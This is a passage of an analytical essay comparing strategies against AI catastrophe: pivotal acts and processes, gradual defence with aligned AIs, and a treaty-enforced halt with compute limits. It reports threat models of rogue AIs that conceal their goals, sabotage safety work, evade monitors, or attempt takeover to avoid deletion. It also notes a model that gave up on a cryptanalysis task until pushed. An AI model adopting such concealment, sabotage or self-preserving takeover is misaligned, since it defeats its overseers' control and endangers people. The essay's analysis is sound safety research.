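Wentworth later reviewed the post and wrote that he should "lose at least some Bayes points" because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, which was some evidence against his view. There was still no ban, and he did not expect one.

The United States has since restricted the research itself. In May 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, carried out the order through notices that May and June, which are listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The order also called for a permanent policy, which the White House approved on 20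 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, extending the range of species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. Scientists first assess their own projects. An independent body then reviews those that might be dangerous and may audit up to a quarter of those in which scientists saw no danger. A scientist who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

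This is still much less than a worldwide ban. In a footnote, the U.S. Government says it would need new legislation to stop all such research by American institutions. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous work that others pay for, and those that receive none are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The government urges other countries to stop this research, but the policy does not bind them. American agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until they have issued it and set up the new reviews.

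Many scientists dislike the result. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would weaken the country's response to infectious disease, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre. Even some who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules more confusing, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told the site's source that the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

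Yudkowsky's challenge has therefore been only partly met. One powerful government has stopped funding the research despite objections from many people in the field, which is more than he or Wentworth seemed to expect. But governments have not acted jointly, and even American laboratories can continue with private money. The policy could also be reversed, as happened when the United States paused funding for some of this work, on three kinds of virus, in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017.

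The way it happened also differs from Critch's plan. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how the dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from animals pushed a decades-old argument among experts into national politics. Scientists had been able to show outsiders the dangers of gain-of-function research for years, but its political importance changed because of a pandemic that killed millions of people and that many suspected the research had caused.

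A limited accident might do the same for AI, but nobody can plan on one, and the first serious failure might be too large to learn from. The American government could also act easily on pathogens because it funded the research. Most of the leading AI companies get their money from private investors, so withholding research grants would barely affect them. A government that wanted to stop them would need powers over private companies, which the American policy on pathogens still doesn't provide.

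### Which idea narrows the search

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to excluding acts. In his comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he wanted people to look for acts that are less destructive than burning GPUs and easier to align. He thought humanity should choose a process if one turned out to be the most promising option. He suggested using AGI to simulate thousands of fast-thinking copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch the world's AGI projects and intervene locally before any became dangerous. This would damage less property than burning GPUs, but it would still be a pivotal act in the narrow sense if one company ran the copies and stopped its rivals by force.

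Bensinger expected that something discrete and act-like would be necessary, and saw no reason to discard options when so few might work. He also worried that proposals with many actors would be absurdly complicated, like Rube Goldberg machines. Extra steps take time, add points of failure, and make it harder to find the flaw in a plan. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of a group learning how to build one, unless somebody completed a pivotal act or process first. Delaying careful projects unnecessarily seemed suicidal to him, because he thought they would already be slower than careless ones.

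He also pointed out that "safer" can mean either that a company is less likely to cause a disaster itself or that the world is less exposed to disasters from any source. A company that renounces pivotal acts may become safer in the first sense while leaving the world more exposed to disasters that others cause. He compared this to the early Covid-19 pandemic, when American regulators restricted testing, which reduced the harm from bad tests but led to much more harm from the lack of tests. Critch had argued mainly for the first kind of safety, though his point about frightened competitors also bears on the second.

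Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thought the concept of a pivotal act itself narrowed the search, because by definition it excludes combinations of many small shifts that would together change the outcome. One of his examples was a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers per year to take safety seriously.

To put numbers on his example, suppose that a fifth of the remaining careless developers become careful each year, and that the yearly risk starts at 10% and falls in proportion to the number still careless. The chance of surviving forever is then about 60%, or about 48% after allowing for a 20% chance that the process does nothing. If the risk stayed at 10%, the chance would be zero. No single year's work would count as pivotal. But the risk might fall more slowly than the number of careless developers, because the last to change could be the most reckless.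 If one of them is enough to destroy the world, converting the others first may achieve much less.

The worry about extra steps also depends on whether every step must succeed. If ten steps must all succeed and each has an independent 90% chance, the whole plan has a 35% chance. If instead ten separate measures each cut the remaining risk by a fifth, together they remove 89% of the original risk, and if three of them fail, the other seven still remove 79%. Kulveit had this second kind of plan in mind, but Critch's immune system is mostly the first kind, since it fails if the network does not detect the rogue AI, if people do not approve the response, or if the emitter does not work.

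Kulveit traced the disagreement to two deeper ones. He thought Bensinger expected sudden jumps in AI progress, and therefore in solutions too. He also thought that people who consider disaster almost certain have more reason to gamble on drastic acts. Bensinger rejected both explanations. He saw a pivotal act as a specific solution to a specific problem, not a desperate gamble. He expected a jump because AGI is an invention that either works or does not, and because the same general abilities are useful in physics, chemistry and biology. He did not think this required a general belief that the world changes suddenly. Kulveit still suspected that a shared intuition had shaped the arguments, because Bensinger's views about sudden dangers and sudden solutions fit together so closely.

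They also disagreed about which idea was being stigmatised. Bensinger accused Critch of making pivotal acts harder to discuss, and argued that even someone who saw only a 10% chance that such an act would be necessary should want people to be ready for it. Kulveit replied that the wider world might well view pivotal acts with suspicion, but that people on LessWrong, the forum where they were writing, were more likely to dismiss gentle and "boring" solutions as unworkable.

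At the end of the exchange, Kulveit gave Bensinger's route, planned pivotal acts as most people on LessWrong imagine them, about a 2 to 5% chance of turning out to be the solution. Bensinger also put the chance at about 2 to 5% that Kulveit's route, pivotal processes, would be what saves the future, if anything does. He proposed that both sides openly discuss both options while stating how unlikely they found them.

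These numbers are guesses, but Bensinger's matters to the argument that only a pivotal act can prevent disaster. He thought an act was very likely to be necessary and that most of humanity's hope lay in one, though he did not consider a process impossible. In his view, the choice between a pivotal act and an unaligned AGI approximates humanity's options well, and people should keep looking for exceptions.

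### How a pivotal process does on the three tests

By Critch's definition, no single actor in a pivotal process forces the outcome with AGI, but a real attempt could still become a pivotal act. One commenter noted that a company with an AGI could influence governments in many ways, from ordinary lobbying to secretly controlling them. If the company secretly controlled them, it would be forcing the outcome even if every government signed the agreement. The immune system might also involve force against countries that refused to join, though joint force by many states without AGI would not make it a pivotal act in the narrow sense.

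Whether a process lowers the yearly risk far enough depends on what the institutions build. For a system like Critch's, it depends on how much of the risk lies in participating countries and how often the system stops a rogue AI there. The table assumes a yearly risk of 10% without the system.

| Share of risk in participating countries | Share of those cases stopped | Remaining yearly risk | Chance of surviving 20 years | 100 years |
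|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.5% | 21% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.5% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.9% | 68% | 15% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.2% | 96% | 82% |

A system that covered 90% of the risk and stopped 90% of those cases would be a great help for two decades and could give people time to find something better, but it would not be enough for a century. The figures are also optimistic, because careless developers could move to countries that had not joined, and a capable AI could learn to avoid detection. On the other hand, a gradual process can lower the risk before it is finished, while an attempt at a pivotal act may bring no benefit until it succeeds.

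Nobody has shown that people could carry out such a process in time. A commenter on the June post thought the dispute depended on whether a process could plausibly reach any pivotal outcome. If no other actor had the hardware to build AGI, the world would clearly be safe from new AGI projects, but it is hard to see many institutions bringing this about together. The commenter doubted that anyone could build the immune system, or that it would be enough. Another reader thought a Manhattan Project for technical alignment was much more likely to succeed than a pivotal process.

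Critch argues that a distributed process is safer and more practical than a single act by a single institution. He does not claim that humanity will succeed, and his argument could be true even if both approaches are unlikely to work. To show that Yudkowsky's first premise is false, Critch or somebody else would have to replace the immune system with a proposal specific enough to check. They would have to name the institutions that would build each part, explain why those institutions would take part, and describe what they would do about any that refuse.

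## Reducing the danger gradually with many safe AI systems

Critch's immune system could only work if many institutions agreed to build it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, thinks aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the danger without a grand plan of that kind. He replied to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), where he writes that the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "seems misguided" because no particular act has to be pivotal. He describes three ways in which aligned systems can help:

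- They can speed up alignment research, which makes later and stronger systems safer.
- They can demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is.
- They can use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

"Free energy", a term borrowed from physics, here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as badly protected computers and easy profits. If safe AIs have already secured the computers and are competing for the profits, a rogue AI has fewer opportunities to grow. A rogue AI that starts with a thousandth of the resources of all other AIs combined would overtake them in ten months if it doubled its resources relative to theirs every month, but it would never catch up if competition held it to their rate of growth. This wouldn't help against an AI that could kill everybody with that initial thousandth, because it wouldn't need to grow.

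Christiano also objects to the kind of power a pivotal act requires. A laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers against everyone's will could dictate anything else it liked, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Persuading governments to restrict AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival. He acknowledges stating most of his disagreements without arguing for them, and says that someone who knew more about government might be justified in being more pessimistic.

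### Why the speed of progress matters

Aligned systems can only help in these ways if AI becomes very useful well before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano expects this because he thinks AIs will improve AI much as human researchers do, and will get better at it gradually. He argues that by the time an AI can double the pace of AI research, AIs should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. He also expects that before any AI can build the nanomachines in Yudkowsky's stories, other AIs will have either transformed human science or killed people in "more boring ways".

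He also doubts that AIs would hide their abilities until they could strike. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back. So a system able to design nanomachines should have predecessors that publicly did something slightly less impressive.

Christiano's proposal is a partial answer to Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act. It requires many AIs that each make the next few years a little safer, rather than a weak AI that stops every other project. These AIs can become more capable as the methods for controlling them improve.

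But he concedes a lot to Yudkowsky. He thinks the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, and possibly within months. A catastrophe could be a sudden coup. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market will not force them to solve it in time. He sees very little chance that humanity would keep control of its future if very powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere.

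Faster alignment research also does not help if the research that makes AI powerful speeds up equally. If alignment would take ten years of work and dangerous AI is five years away, then making both kinds of research five times as fast means that alignment takes two years and dangerous AI arrives in one. Alignment research has to speed up more than the research that makes AI powerful, or somebody has to hold that research back.

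### Two feedback loops

In March 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a strategy around this comparison in *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025). He describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AIs help developers build even more capable AIs. In the other, AIs that people can use safely help them make the next generation safe, judge how dangerous it is, and slow development when necessary. The strategy is to keep the second loop ahead of the first, or use it to restrain the first.

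Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI labour, but he also wants AIs to make the rest of the world harder to attack. They could find and fix security flaws, watch for rogue AIs, detect attempts to manipulate people, and develop faster tests and vaccines against engineered diseases. He doubts that competing for free energy is the best use of safety work. Like Christiano, he thinks the necessary improvements can come from a very large number of actions by many agents, which he suggests calling a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

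The best time to do all this would be what he calls the sweet spot, when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but still unable to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can slow down only for a limited time, he suggests they might do it then, because AIs could do far more with a year's delay than human researchers could have done earlier. He does not think this argument is decisive, because slowing down early might give people practice at it, and people would be right to doubt a company that races towards dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last moment.

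The sweet spot might also not exist. Carlsmith takes three objections to the strategy especially seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety work is good. A power-seeking AI may sabotage safety work while doing other work well. And an AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, in which case people would have to align it before it could help them with alignment. The last objection is a broader form of Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts.

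Even if there is a level of capability at which AI is useful and still safe, developers may pass through it too quickly. A contributor to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thinks progress could be gradual and predictable until an AI can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. The hard part would be stopping at an AI that can do research but is not yet much more competent than people. Any plan to build up defences with such AIs depends on stopping there.

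According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought as of early 2024 that humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. This would probably require a long worldwide pause in AI development. Carlsmith thinks such a pause would be so hard to achieve that it would be foolish to give up on using AI labour for alignment before anyone has seriously tried it.

One commenter objected that Carlsmith's basic model follows a single developer, when each developer has its own capability level and its own limit on what it can handle safely, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed the importance of multiple actors in an earlier essay and left them out of the model for simplicity.

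### The deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, had already taken competing developers into account in 2022. He uses the term "deployment problem" for the question of what a company should do when it is about to build extremely powerful AI. If the company moves too fast, it may cause a catastrophe itself, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful developer may get there first. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) works through this problem for an imaginary company called Magma, in a world otherwise much like today's.

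Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the racers. He hopes that cautious developers and governments will together be strong enough to contain the incautious ones, either by keeping them from deploying misaligned AIs or by keeping such AIs from causing a catastrophe after deployment. The second possibility separates his view from the argument for a pivotal act, which assumes that somebody has to stop every dangerous project.

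Some of his proposals, such as alignment research and demonstrations of danger, resemble Christiano's and Carlsmith's. He also wants companies to protect their AIs from theft, share safety methods widely while keeping more dangerous knowledge secret, and make deals that let them avoid racing. He thinks a cautious company should deploy its AI quickly once it is confident enough that the AI is safe, so that others have protection when a careless company deploys a dangerous one.

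He does not expect the market to produce this behaviour. Even if making an AI safe took only 10% more effort, he would be very nervous, because so many developers might skip it. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, one of his main hopes would be that governments monitor dangerous projects around the world and stop them, with measures from sanctions to cyberwarfare or even military attack.

In July 2025, Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. He still thought that, even if people remained reckless, things were about as likely to go well as badly. This is far more optimistic than Yudkowsky's view that recklessness will be fatal almost regardless of what else happens, but Karnofsky also thinks people are taking far more risk than they should.

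### Whether defence can keep up with attack

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, challenges the hope that safe AIs will protect the world. He considers a range of defences and finds most inadequate, because attacking may be much easier than defending and a single AGI that escapes control anywhere may be enough to cause a disaster.

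This problem affects some of the defences on Carlsmith's list more than others. It may affect software least, because programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that code has no flaws of a given kind. If AIs made such proofs easier to produce, attackers would find no flaws of that kind in the proven code, however long they searched. But people would still have to install it. If a billion computers needed the new software and 99% got it, ten million would remain open to attack.

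Defense looks harder in biology because an attacker needs only one dangerous pathogen and can choose when and where to release it, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and get it to billions of people. Human attackers may hesitate because they or their families could catch the disease. An AI cannot catch it, although it might still need people to run power stations and chip factories.

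Monitoring would have the same gaps in coverage as Critch's immune system, and even a correct alarm may not lead to action. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano described how a rogue AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, citizens might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

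Safe AIs may also face stricter rules than rogue ones. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the people and companies who own an aligned AI must obey the law and are liable for what it does, while a rogue AI has no such limits. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has suggested that good AIs will stop bad ones, but the law may forbid a company's AI from breaking into someone else's computers to stop a rogue AI. Governments could authorise some countermeasures in advance, though more aggressive ones would more closely resemble the pivotal acts that Christiano wants to avoid.

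Better defensive technology may not solve the problem either. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues against "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that making defence cheaper and more effective is enough to give defenders the advantage. According to the post, such inventions will do some good, but in fewer areas than enthusiasts think. Attackers adapt, and the technology that makes a defence cheaper can also make the attack cheaper.

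Defences have to be more reliable the more often they are attacked. Suppose ten rogue AIs a year try to cause a catastrophe, and defences stop each one independently with a probability of 99%. The chance that at least one gets through in a year is then about 10%. This could be cut to about 1% by defences that stop 99.9% of attempts, or by better alignment that reduces the number of rogue AIs to one a year. Christiano's approach benefits from this, since the reductions in risk from moderate progress on alignment and defence multiply. But failures may not be independent. If most of the world's safe AIs are copies of a few models, a trick that fools one may fool millions of them at once.

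It also matters whether the first failure would be fatal. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons to expect early rogue AIs that are no stronger than humanity. An AI that expects its developers to delete or replace it soon may gamble on a small chance of success. Another may overestimate its own strength, or want something much less than control of the world. People could survive such attacks and learn from them, and a failed takeover would demonstrate the danger more convincingly than anything a laboratory could stage. The worst case for the gradual approach is an AI that waits until it can win. Christiano argues that training selects against hidden abilities, which would make this less likely, but an AI could show all its abilities and still conceal what it wants.

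### Deterrence and a large lead

Attack can be easier than defence without leading to disaster. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, yet the threat of retaliation has so far helped to prevent one. Similar threats could make governments and companies guard their AIs more carefully. They could also restrain a rogue AI that has something to lose, such as one that could bargain for its continued existence. They would do little against an AI that expects its developers to delete it anyway, or one that nobody can trace.

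A large lead could help more, because careful developers who are a year ahead can have their AIs look for weaknesses a year before a careless developer has an AI that could exploit them. But the lead has to be longer than the time it takes to repair what they find. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That would be enough time to update a web browser, but probably not to replace the control systems of power grids or build vaccine factories in every region. A thief who copied the leading company's model could also end the lead immediately.

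A recent case shows how a lead can work. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method that lets a computer check whether a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, working with one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack reduces the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

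Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. Wetmore, who writes for the security company Entrust, considers the episode a success for the review process. No bank or website had to change anything, because nobody was using HAWK yet.

Christiano and Carlsmith hope for this sort of thing, but it was an easy case. The company with the most capable model wanted to report the flaw, and the remedy was to abandon a proposal. If a hostile group had found a similar weakness in a scheme that billions of devices already used, the same ability would have helped the attacker. We also can't infer much from a success in cryptography about defence against engineered diseases or political manipulation.

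Other parts of the same research are less encouraging. Anthropic also had Claude look for better attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first, Claude kept concluding that there was nothing to find. It succeeded only after a researcher pushed it several times to look for new ideas. This is a harmless example of a problem that Carlsmith's strategy has to solve, because an AI that could help with safety won't do so if people don't know how to get it to try.

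The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Christiano wrote in 2022 that in almost every field, checking a result is much easier than producing it. The HAWK attack fits that rule because anyone can run it and see whether it works, but the AES attack does not, though the researchers were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject first. Anthropic adds that AIs already find software bugs faster than people can sort, verify and repair them. Defenders still have to do that work after finding a flaw, while an attacker can use it at once.

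### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano's forecasts had become alarming by November 2026. He began that year's Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto organised by Geoffrey Hinton, by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 21% a year. He hoped the true figure was lower because governments might abruptly slow or stop development.

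He gave more detail in an interview published the same month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He thought no current approach to alignment had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He had joined OpenAI's board by then, but was speaking as a private citizen.

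He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying that they should "stop that right now". He argues that without better security, a company that saw its AI going wrong could not safely slow down, because China might have stolen the AI and carried on.

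Christiano's forecast weakens the case for relying on gradual improvement alone. Safe AIs need time to spread through the economy before they can take the opportunities a rogue AI would exploit, and they would not have that time if one company went from useful AI to superintelligence inside its own data centre within a year. Christiano has not adopted Yudkowsky's strategy, since a pause and better security are not pivotal acts and he still hopes that AIs will work out how to align their successors. He had also allowed in 2022 that the decisive period might last only months.

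### Whether gradual defence is a third option

Christiano's version clearly avoids having one actor force the outcome with AGI, because alignment research can advance and computers can become more secure without anyone stopping another project. The broader versions are harder to classify. Carlsmith includes using AI to develop hacking techniques that could shut down dangerous projects, and a single company that used them this way would perform a pivotal act in the narrow sense. Karnofsky leaves such force to governments, which could use it jointly and without AGI.

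The gradual approach can start lowering the yearly risk now, without a treaty or a breakthrough. Whether it lowers the risk enough depends on developers who take no part in it. Better alignment methods protect the world from these developers' AIs only if the developers adopt them, so making the methods cheap and easy to use may matter as much as inventing them. The world would have to defend itself against the AIs of those who still refuse. If early rogue AIs are weak and attacks leave survivors who can improve their defences, the risk could keep falling. But if any small group can eventually build an AI that kills everyone in one attempt, even excellent defences will probably fail at some point.

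This approach has a practical advantage over both a pivotal act and Critch's immune system, because companies already sell security software and use AI in alignment research, and they can do more of both without a new institution. But they need a reason to spend enough of their best AIs' time on safety instead of on building the next product, and neither Christiano nor Carlsmith expects ordinary competition to provide one. They also need enough time, and if Christiano's latest forecast is right, they will have it only if somebody slows AI development.

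## An international halt to advanced AI development

The most direct way to slow AI development is for governments to stop it everywhere, and Yudkowsky mentioned this possibility in his argument for a pivotal act. In item 4 of his 2022 list, he wrote that if all powerful actors held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". Such a halt would be a third option, but he then argued as if nobody could bring it about.

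The dispute is over whether governments could impose a halt and maintain it. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot stop rivals who are about as capable as they are. This holds for one laboratory facing another, but a government is much stronger than the laboratories in its territory and can close them by law. The argument applies again between governments, because the United States cannot close a laboratory in China without China's consent or a conflict.

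### How MIRI came to prefer a halt

Yudkowsky himself called for a halt in March 2023, nine months after he published the list. In an article for *TIME* magazine, he wrote that governments would have to, at a minimum, ban large new training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) indefinitely and worldwide, through an international agreement that they were willing to enforce.

MIRI changed its strategy the same year. It explained in its 2024 strategy statement that it had previously had much more hope in a solution that relied on aligned AI, because the difficulties of negotiating and enforcing a worldwide halt were so obvious. It had since lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found politicians and the public more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic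 and OpenAI signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

MIRI still thought that its new policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. So MIRI, where the argument for a pivotal act arose, came to rank the exception in item 4 above the pivotal act because it had changed its estimates of options it already knew about. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

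Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the statement, writing that she expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. But MIRI's public position hardened, and its end-of-year update called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024).

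Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's governance researchers published a longer version of the treaty that November. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft is detailed enough to check, unlike Critch's proposal for an immune system.

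### What the draft agreement would do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping development well before anyone builds an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how close developers can safely get to that point, the halt would come even before an AGI that could do AI research by itself.

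The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Other powers could join the council later, and a technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. For this reason, which is also the reasoning of item 4, they want every country to take part. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

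Nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use:

- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many for its V3 model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to submit their code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
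- Below 10²² operations, developers would need no permission.
- Further training of models that already exist could use at most 10²³ operations.

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is practical because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors.

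Inspectors would check what the chips at declared facilities were doing by using cameras and measuring power use and network traffic. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow models to run. Operators would also have to declare their computations, and inspectors could repeat some of them to check the declarations. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

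The agreement would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. This follows item 4, which requires progress in both hardware and software to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

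Members would not sell AI chips to countries that refused to join. If such a country, or a member, tried to build a superintelligence, the others would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or attack the data centre. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The others could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

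### Falling computing needs

Limits on computation become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the requirement about sevenfold.

The table shows the effect on a training run that would require 100,000 chips at the start of a halt, assuming the run lasts just as long, chips do not improve and the trend does not reach a natural limit.

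| Pace of progress in algorithms during the halt | Chips needed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year, as before | 410 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Half that pace | 6,400 | 410 | 2 |
| A tenth of that pace | 58,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |

If research continued at the old pace, the agreement would fail within ten years, because anyone could own the necessary chips without registering them. At a tenth of that pace, a large data centre would still be needed after 20 years, and inspectors could look for it. The limits on research are therefore as important as the register of chips. They are also harder to check, because someone can work on an algorithm with a notebook, without the heavy electricity use of a data centre.

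Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different kind of AI, and that the agreement would fail if they succeeded. In a talk about the plan, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that it is particularly difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

### Secret projects and open breaches

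Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 400 would take only a month, and its chips would cost about $12.5 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A project that could break the ban in a month might therefore escape notice. The danger is that such a project could also have better algorithms. Passing the limit would not by itself cause a disaster, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

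The limit on further training of existing models looks easier to break. Sixteen unregistered chips could pass 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. They don't have enough memory to fully retrain the largest models, but people could still use them to modify many freely downloadable models, which no government can recall.

The United States and China would have the most to hide and the best means of hiding it. Members could request an inspection of any suspicious site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously, so the rule as drafted would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and the inspectors already at declared facilities.

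A country could also break the agreement openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. The other members would have that long to decide on a response and carry it out. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but rejected this to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They suggest that the United States and China could instead install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips.

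Despite these weaknesses, the agreement would slow a secret project even if it did not stop it. The project would have to work with few chips, avoid recruiting anyone who might report it, and do without the published research that every laboratory now uses. But the agreement has to work for a long time, so small risks add up. For a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, its yearly risk of failure would have to stay at or below about 0.35%.

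### How long a halt would last

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt may need to last decades, because alignment is probably difficult and governments would have to prepare for unemployment, misuse and extreme concentrations of power. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

They suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. It is unclear how researchers would establish this record. They could test their methods on the models that the agreement allows, but much of the worry about superintelligence is that methods that work on weak systems will fail on strong ones. The technical body could authorise larger training runs for safety research, though each exception would bring back some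 of the danger.

MIRI had noted a related problem in its strategy statement, that officials may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume AI development. One answer, from Soares, was to stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead enhance human intelligence or run human minds as software, because it would be much clearer whether this had succeeded. Arbital's version of this route had not explained how careless developers would be held back in the meantime, which a halt would do if it lasted long enough.

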